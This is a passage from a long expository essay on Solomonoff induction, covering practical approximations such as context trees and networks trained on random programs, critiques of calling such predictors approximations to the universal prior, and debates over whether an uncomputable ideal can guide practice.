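once *n* is at least |*S*|. The first term is the penalty for not knowing the tree, and the second is the penalty for not knowing the probabilities. For the three-leaf tree with a maximum depth of 3, the total is about 36 bits over a million bits of data. Like the regret bound for *M*, this holds on every sequence.

The method still misses some very simple patterns. A short program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). In the long run, all binary strings of a given length appear equally often in this stream, so a context tree of any fixed depth eventually loses close to 1 bit per symbol. *M*'s total loss is at most the length of the program.

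Enlarging the model class can add little loss and little computation. In *Context Tree Switching*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) describe a version of context tree weighting that can switch between models as the data come in, which helps if the source changes its behaviour. In the basic form of their technique, choosing between two models with one switch in a million bits adds at most about 42 bits of loss. The full method takes the same time and memory as context tree weighting, up to a constant factor, and consistently compressed a standard set of test files better.

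Context trees also led to a working version of the theoretical agent AIXI. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with one over context trees and uses random sampling to plan ahead, but otherwise keeps the form of AIXI's rule for choosing actions. If the environment follows fixed rules that depend on a limited number of recent steps, and the trees are deep enough, the total expected squared error of the agent's predictions grows only logarithmically. The agent has no such guarantee for environments with a longer memory.

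### Training a network on random programs

Calculating *M(x)* requires running every program, but drawing a sample from *M* only requires feeding coin tosses to one machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore ran random programs and trained neural networks to predict each next symbol of the output.

The four-program machine from the beginning shows why this could work. Of its outputs that begin with 0000 and have a fifth bit, four in five continue with a 0, so a network that minimises its average log loss will learn to give that 0 a probability of 4/5, even though it never sees the programs. The normalised prior gives the same probability, because the training ignores positions where a program printed nothing. With unlimited data and perfect training, a sufficiently powerful network would reproduce the normalised cut-off prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions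 unrealistic.

Their programs used a language with only seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The most successful were transformers, the design behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Other training data came from random context trees and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

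| Training data | Test data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| context trees | context trees | context tree weighting, which is optimal here | the largest transformer matches it and the largest LSTM comes close |
| 15 tasks | 15 tasks | the other networks | the largest transformer is clearly the best |
| random programs | random programs | an upper limit on *M*'s loss | every kind of network beats it |
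| random programs | 15 tasks | uniform guessing | transformers are slightly more accurate |

The first result is the strongest because the optimal forecasts are known. A network trained only on examples made nearly the same forecasts as an exact Bayesian mixture over a vast number of trees, although that mixture is not universal.

The result for random programs is much weaker evidence. Nobody could compute *M*'s loss on these data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on it that counts only one program per sequence, a shortened version of the one that generated it. Each instruction in that program adds 2.8 bits to the bound. *M* adds up all the programs that print the sequence, so its loss is lower than the bound, and a network's loss can fall below the bound without coming close to *M*'s.

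Most of the training data were also very simple. Only about one program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, which would be about 13,000 of the 64 million sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues later raised the share of interesting sequences from 0.02% to 2.5% by choosing some instructions more often than others, but they had not yet retrained the networks on the new data. Longer programs were too rare to learn individually. Any particular program of 11 instructions had about a 3% chance of appearing in the training data, so a network would have to generalise from other programs to predict its output.

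Transformers also failed on longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of at most 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' predictions quickly got worse after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs did best. This departs greatly from the ideal, because *M*'s bound on total loss holds for data of any length.

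### Results since 2024

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) generates training data by repeatedly passing random strings through randomly initialised neural networks to build up structure. It proves that the resulting data approximate the universal distribution in the limit. A transformer trained on such data could make useful predictions on simple data sets that it had never seen. This supports the modest claim that a model can learn useful patterns from random computations before it sees any real data.

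*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far the ideal's guarantees still hold if a network has limited capacity, imperfect training or a finite number of training sequences. A low average training loss isn't enough to show that they hold. Suppose a network's expected total loss on its training distribution exceeds the ideal mixture's by only 0.001 bits. If one source has a weight of $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million) in that distribution, all of the excess could come from that source's data. The network could then lose about 1,000 bits more than the ideal on that source.

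Cryptography sets another limit. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, random programs will sometimes behave like one, and no amount of training will let a fast network predict those programs' output nearly as well as the cut-off prior does.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

A network may also be biased toward simplicity before it is trained. Sterkenburg discusses experiments from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025). Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of a simple neural network at random and recorded how often it computed each Boolean function, which gives a 0 or a 1 for every combination of binary inputs.

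The probability of a function roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by referring back to repeated strings. A function whose description is 10 bits shorter is therefore about 1,000 times as likely. There are $2^{128}$ functions of seven inputs, so choosing one uniformly would give each a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Under the rule above, a function with a 20-bit description would have a probability of about one in a million. The result did not depend much on how Mingard and colleagues sampled the parameters.

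They suggest that this preference helps explain why neural networks generalise well, provided that real data are simple in the same sense. They also see a qualitative similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. But Lempel–Ziv complexity can be far from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but a compressor that relies on repeated strings can barely shorten them. The experiments therefore show a preference for one computable kind of simplicity, and it takes separate evidence about real data to show that they are simple in the same way.

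### Does everything count as an approximation?

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) compares transformers in general with Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn from examples in their input may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg's point that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to *M* applies here too, and he concludes that such descriptions are empty. Consider a contrarian predictor that gives a probability of 7/8 to whichever bit has been rarer so far. On a stream of 0s, it loses 3 bits at every step after the first. Yet someone could make it an approximation to *M* in this way:

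1. Build a machine that checks whether its input begins with 1,000 1s. If it does, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input.
2. On any other input, the machine uses the bits after the first 0 as coin tosses to generate data from the contrarian predictor.
3. Cut off the search at 1,000 bits. No program that runs on the ordinary machine is short enough to count, so on short data the forecasts are almost exactly the contrarian's.

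This machine is universal, and a high enough cut-off would include the ordinary programs. But calling either the contrarian predictor or a successful predictor an approximation to *M* does not explain its performance. Sterkenburg compares this to the complaint that Bayesianism is empty because one can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result of a Bayesian inference.

The best reply is to choose a natural machine and the cut-offs before looking at the results, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with their language and their limits on running time and output. Measurements of a network's regret could then provide evidence against the claim that it approximates that particular prior. The contrarian predictor would fail such a test on a stream of 0s.

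This reply makes the claim testable, but the choice of machine still needs a justification. Sterkenburg notes that arguments for one machine look like arguments for a particular inductive bias, or set of assumptions about which patterns are likely. A theorem by Grau-Moya and colleagues supports him by showing that, under mild conditions, choosing random programs with different probabilities gives the exact Solomonoff prior for some other universal machine. If developers favour programs that resemble human tasks and the network improves, universality can't explain the improvement, because the prior was already universal before the change.

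*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that in the experiments with random programs, the structure comes from the process that generates the programs, while the network learns by ordinary training. The network may still have learned to imitate a mixture over programs, since the results with context trees show that networks can imitate some mixtures. Whether it did is harder to test for a language model trained on human text, because there is no specified machine or cut-off to compare it with.

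A neural network's ability to represent every function does not explain its success. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms can also approximate arbitrary functions, but nobody expects them to generalise as well as neural networks do.

Researchers could test the claim about random programs directly on a small scale. The seven-instruction language has about 47 million programs of at most nine instructions, and an ordinary computer could run them all for 1,000 steps each within minutes. Researchers could then calculate the cut-off prior exactly, train a network on samples from it, and measure how far the network's forecasts differ from the correct ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues made this kind of comparison for context trees but not for programs.

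## Is an ideal that nobody can compute a useful guide?

Solomonoff knew that no algorithm could compute his prior, but he still wanted people to judge practical methods by it. In 1997 he wrote that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". His critics doubt that anyone can follow a standard if they can't tell how close they are to it.

### A standard to measure against

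Rathmanner and Hutter separate solving a problem in theory from finding practical approximations. They argue that Solomonoff solved the theoretical problem of induction, and that the lack of an exact algorithm matters only for the practical one. Similarly, quantum electrodynamics can in principle predict almost any chemical process, but the calculations are usually far too long, so chemists use simpler methods such as the Hartree–Fock approximation. Twenty moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position. Competitors can't work out the shortest solution in their heads, but they can compare their move counts with twenty to see how much room they have to improve.

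No algorithm can compute *M*, although one can find the shortest solution to a Rubik's Cube. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this difference matters little in practice, because a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe is as useless as an impossible one. They concede that good approximations may be easier to find for problems that are computable but infeasible.

Another difference, harder to dismiss, is that nobody can measure how far a forecast is from *M*'s, whereas a competitor's moves can be counted and compared with 20, and a Hartree–Fock calculation can be checked against a measurement. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, accepts that the distance can't be measured but thinks forecasters rarely need to know it.

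The ideal has led to at least one practical tool, a measure of how similar two objects are. Let *K(x|y)* be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it can read *y*. The distance between *x* and *y* is then

$$\frac{\max\{K(x|y),\,K(y|x)\}}{\max\{K(x),\,K(y)\}}.$$

If two texts each take 1,000 bits to describe alone, but only 200 bits given the other, the distance between them is 0.2. No algorithm can compute this distance, so researchers replace *K* with the size of a file after ordinary compression. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this method reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA alone, and grouped more than 50 languages by their common roots. The researchers knew what to approximate from the uncomputable definition, but it couldn't guarantee that a particular compressor would detect the relevant similarities, so they had to test that.

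### Chess and logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defends the ideal by arguing that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are still confused about what the problem is. He thinks Solomonoff removed this confusion for prediction, and he uses chess as an example of how this can help. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end and then working backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. But Shannon already understood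 what a chess program had to do, which Poe had not.

The obvious objection is that perfect chess is computable and *M* is not. Shannon's procedure can play a small game such as noughts and crosses perfectly in a fraction of a second. Even in chess, if a short search finds a forced checkmate, no deeper search can overturn it. An estimate of *M*'s prediction never becomes final in this way. Shannon also described a version that looks only a few moves ahead and could play a reasonable game on the hardware of his time, but a search for *M* cut off at a feasible point finds only very simple patterns.

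A procedure that assumes unlimited computing power may also reveal little about how to build an efficient one. One way to sort a list of names is to try every possible order until the names are alphabetical. For 20 names there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, and trying them all doesn't show how to sort the list in fewer than 100 comparisons, as efficient methods do. Still, anyone who can describe this procedure knows what a sorted list is, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only that.

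A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the rules of chess determine who has won before anyone proposes a way to play. In induction, the ideal has to supply both the standard of success and the procedure, and both depend on the choice of universal machine. It is also unclear whether any formal ideal can cover every hypothesis a person might consider. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* imagines extending the theory to hypotheses written in a more powerful logic. Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that such a logic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If an alien claimed to own a device that decides which of those sentences are true, the extended method would assign the claim probability zero, while a person would give it at least a small chance.

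Rathmanner and Hutter also compare Solomonoff induction to classical logic, which they regard as the solution to the problem of deductive reasoning. This comparison fits better in one way, because logic remains the standard for proofs even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement follows from given axioms. But a mathematician who has found a proof can check it line by line, and nothing similar is possible for *M*'s predictions, although any program that prints a string proves that *M* gives that string at least a certain probability.

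### Learning a language from examples

Theorems about an uncomputable learner can contribute to real disputes, such as the one over how children acquire language. Children hear many grammatical sentences, but adults rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of what human languages are like. Many cognitive scientists took a 1967 theorem by Gold, who also introduced identification in the limit, as support for this view. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a family from grammatical examples alone if the family contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

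Suppose, for example, that a language contains the phrases "very good", "very very good" and so on, either without end or up to some maximum number of "very"s. If a learner guesses that there is no maximum when there is one, she will never hear a phrase that proves her wrong. If she always guesses that the longest phrase so far is the maximum, she will never reach the right answer if there is no maximum. Any compromise between these strategies also fails for at least one of these languages, given some order of examples.

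In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi changed the goal from naming the language to predicting what speakers will say. They assume that a computable process involving chance produces everything the learner hears. They model this process as a monotone machine that takes coin tosses as input and cannot erase its output, just as a speaker cannot take back words. If *k* bits describe the process and the learner predicts with *M*, Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits her expected total squared error to about 0.35*k*. Her predictions therefore approach the right probabilities, even though she never hears an ungrammatical example.

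The learner also stops expecting ungrammatical sentences. Let $\Delta_t$ be the probability that she gives at step *t* to continuations that the language does not allow. Then

$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{E}[\Delta_t] \le k \ln 2.$$

The bound follows from dominance. The true process gives the allowed continuations a total probability of 1, while the learner gives them at most $1 - \Delta_t$. The relative entropy at that step is therefore at least $-\ln(1-\Delta_t)$, which is never less than $\Delta_t$, and the relative entropies of all steps sum to at most $k \ln 2$. If describing the process takes a million bits, the errors add up to at most 693,000. Over 100 million words, they average less than 0.7% per word. Chater and Vitányi also prove that if the learner uses her predictions to choose her own words, then with high probability nobody could tell her sentences from the language she has heard.

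None of this contradicts Gold, whose learner must name the language exactly, whatever order the examples come in. When chance selects the examples, the absence of a phrase becomes evidence. Suppose that in the language without a maximum, one phrase in ten has more than three "very"s. The probability of hearing no such phrase among 200 would be less than one in a billion, so a learner who hears none can be fairly sure that the language has a maximum. Gold's theorem applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, so that power alone would not have been enough.

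Chater and Vitányi's theorems show only that grammatical examples contain enough information, in principle, to learn a language. Chater and Vitányi do not claim to have shown that children can learn the way their learner does. That learner is uncomputable, and they prove nothing about whether a child hears enough speech. The result about grammaticality also assumes that speakers make no mistakes. The theorems are still a good answer to anyone who claims that no learner could succeed without innate knowledge, however many examples she heard.

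The computational linguists Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin reply that the main obstacle is the computation needed to construct a grammar from the data, not a lack of information. Cryptography gives some support to this reply, because a secure pseudorandom generator is a simple source that no efficient learner can predict. If such generators exist, the theorem cannot hold for efficient learners unless it covers a narrower class of languages. Researchers in grammatical inference have narrowed the class in this way, and have found efficient algorithms for families of grammars that may include all natural languages.

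Chater and Vitányi's approach also has a computable version, which Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) describe in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* by scaling the approach down to a single construction. Researchers compare specific grammars by how briefly each one describes the data, instead of searching through all programs. For example, English speakers say "I donated the book to the library" but not "I donated the library the book", although "gave" allows both orders. Suppose one grammar allows both orders for "donate" and assigns them equal probability, while another needs 50 extra bits to list the verb as an exception. The second grammar needs one bit fewer for each use of "donate" in the accepted order, so it gives the shorter description after more than 50 uses. A child who heard the verb ten times a year would have enough evidence after about five years.

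Researchers can test estimates like this against what speakers accept. But someone has to supply the two grammars, so the method measures how much evidence a child has. It does not explain how she finds the right grammar, which is the subject of Clark and Lappin's objection.

### When approximating is just as hard

Many cognitive scientists model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. The number of steps needed for exact inference can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so defenders of these models often say that the brain only approximates it. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected that even approximating the answer is intractable for some of these models.

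A puzzle with coins and a lamp shows how this can happen. It starts with a logical formula that has 100 variables, each either true or false.

1. Toss a coin for each variable, where heads means "true". Then toss one more coin, the switch.
2. If the switch lands heads, the lamp lights when the other tosses make the formula true.
3. If the switch lands tails, the lamp lights only when all 100 other coins land heads.
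4. The lamp lights. Estimate the probability that the switch landed heads.

If *s* combinations of true and false satisfy the formula, the answer is *s*/(*s*+1). This is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. Anyone who could always estimate the probability with an error below 0.25 could therefore tell whether a formula has a solution. That problem is among the hardest in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can make such estimates for formulas of every size unless P = NP. Simulating the lamp many times doesn't help, because the lamp lights less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts when the formula has at most one solution.

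Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij leave open the possibility that brains approximate Bayesian inference, but argue that the word "approximately" doesn't explain how a brain could do it fast enough. They recommend looking for restrictions on the problems people actually face that would make the calculation feasible. For example, inference is fast if the variables form a chain in which each one depends directly only on the one before. The same recommendation makes sense for *M*, where extra time alone would not solve the problem.

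### Closer to the ideal, but worse off

People who cannot satisfy a norm may still benefit from coming closer to it. Sterkenburg compares the gold-standard argument to ideal epistemology, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended. Ideal epistemologists look for norms of rationality that limited reasoners can approximate but cannot satisfy. For instance, a person whose opinions are not fully consistent can try to make them more consistent.

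The philosopher Julia Staffel has studied when this kind of improvement brings more of the ideal's benefits. Suppose someone gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6. She will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one bet can pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. The table shows what happens if she changes her probabilities.

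| Rain | No rain | Certain loss | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 10 cents | 0.05 | 1.45 |

Moving straight towards 0.5 and 0.5 makes her more accurate whatever the weather, and each step reduces the certain loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 also halve the certain loss, but they are much less accurate if it stays dry. So becoming more consistent reliably benefits her only if she changes her probabilities in a suitable way. She can easily calculate which consistent probabilities are nearest to her own, but a forecaster who wants to move towards *M* can't do a similar calculation, because she doesn't know what *M* predicts.

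A related result in economics, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's general theory of second best (1956), shows that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse. Two of the conditions for *M* are including every program and giving each one unlimited time. A forecaster with limited time might try to compensate by including as many programs as she can.

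Suppose three hypotheses fit the 12 bits she has seen. Program A is 10 bits long, predicts that the next bit is 0 and takes a week to run. Program B is 12 bits long, predicts a 1 and takes a second. The third hypothesis, that the bits are fair coin flips, started with a weight of 1/4 and now has the same weight as a 14-bit program. The weights of A, B and the coin hypothesis are therefore in the ratio 16:4:1. The last column of the table gives the expected log loss on the next bit, assuming the mixture of all three gives the right probabilities.

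| Hypotheses included | Probability of a 0 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| coin, A and B | 79% | 0.75 bits |
| coin only | 50% | 1 bit |
| coin and B | 10% | 2.64 bits |

Adding B to the coin makes the forecaster's list more like the ideal one but makes her forecast worse. She would do better to include both programs or neither, but she doesn't have a week to wait for A and can't know what it would predict until it finishes.

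The coin has a fifth of the weight in the mixture with B, so the regret bound guarantees that from now on her total loss will exceed the coin's by at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. If the next bit is a 0, she loses exactly that much extra, and B drops out of the mixture. The extra loss hardly matters over thousands of forecasts, but it could ruin someone who bets everything on the next bit. Not every benefit of the ideal comes with a limit on how much of it can be lost, and Neth's dilemma shows that agreement between reasoners can disappear entirely.

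### What does "approximate *M*" tell anyone to do?

Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate *M* is too weak to help anyone choose a method. There are infinitely many versions of *M*, one for each universal machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also doesn't show which approximations will work better in the short run. Every computable approximation loses universal reliability, which was the reason for admiring *M*. He says the advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether all the mathematics was needed to reach that suggestion.

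Defenders would add that forecasters should give simpler hypotheses more weight. Sterkenburg replies that *M*'s guarantees come from dominance, and that the proofs don't use the preference for short programs. The coin that feeds the universal machine doesn't have to be fair. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of 12%, while a program of two 0s has a probability of only 1%, so the longer program gets more weight. Yet a theorem shows that biased coins produce the same class of priors as fair ones, with the same guarantees. Every predictor also favours whatever is short in some code, so the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone specifies the code.

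Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing knowledge in front of the data. If a forecaster begins with everything science has recorded, the sequence is already very long before she makes her first prediction, and they expect the choice of machine to matter much less. This is a reasonable way to use *M*, but for any fixed record someone can still design a universal machine that gives an odd prediction right after it.

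More practically, Solomonoff says that forecasters need ways to search for good models, compare them, and estimate how well they will predict new data. To compare models, he adds each model's length to its log loss on the data, as in the definition of epiplexity, and prefers the model with the lowest total. To estimate future errors, he recommends cross-validation, which tests a model on data that its designer held back.

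These comparisons don't require knowing *M*'s predictions. Solomonoff reports that a common prediction method compresses English text by a factor of about three, while the best methods reach about six on very large amounts of data. On a text of eight million bits, those factors would give files of about 2.7 million and 1.3 million bits. The common method would therefore miss at least 1.3 million bits of regularity, though nobody can say how much the better one misses.

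Solomonoff also calls incomputability desirable, because only an incomputable method guarantees that a long enough search will reduce the errors as far as possible. But this guarantee applies to a search that never ends, so it doesn't help a forecaster with a deadline.

Sterkenburg could accept all of Solomonoff's practical advice and still deny that it depends on *M*. Cross-validation doesn't need a universal prior, and statisticians can measure the length of a model with whatever code suits their problem. The choice of code can reverse a close comparison between two models. Sterkenburg therefore recommends thinking directly about which patterns a method assumes are likely and whether the data have them.

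The best reply may be that people can use *M* to find a method's weaknesses, even if they can't use it to choose a method. *M* loses little on any sequence that a short program prints. If a practical method keeps losing on such a sequence, it is missing a specific pattern, and a comparison with similar methods might never reveal this. For example, context trees of any fixed depth miss the pattern in the whole numbers written one after another in binary. A developer who knows about the gap can add a hypothesis to cover it, which usually adds only a few bits to the method's loss on other sequences. By Putnam's argument, other gaps will always remain, and she has to decide which ones matter for her data because *M* doesn't determine that.
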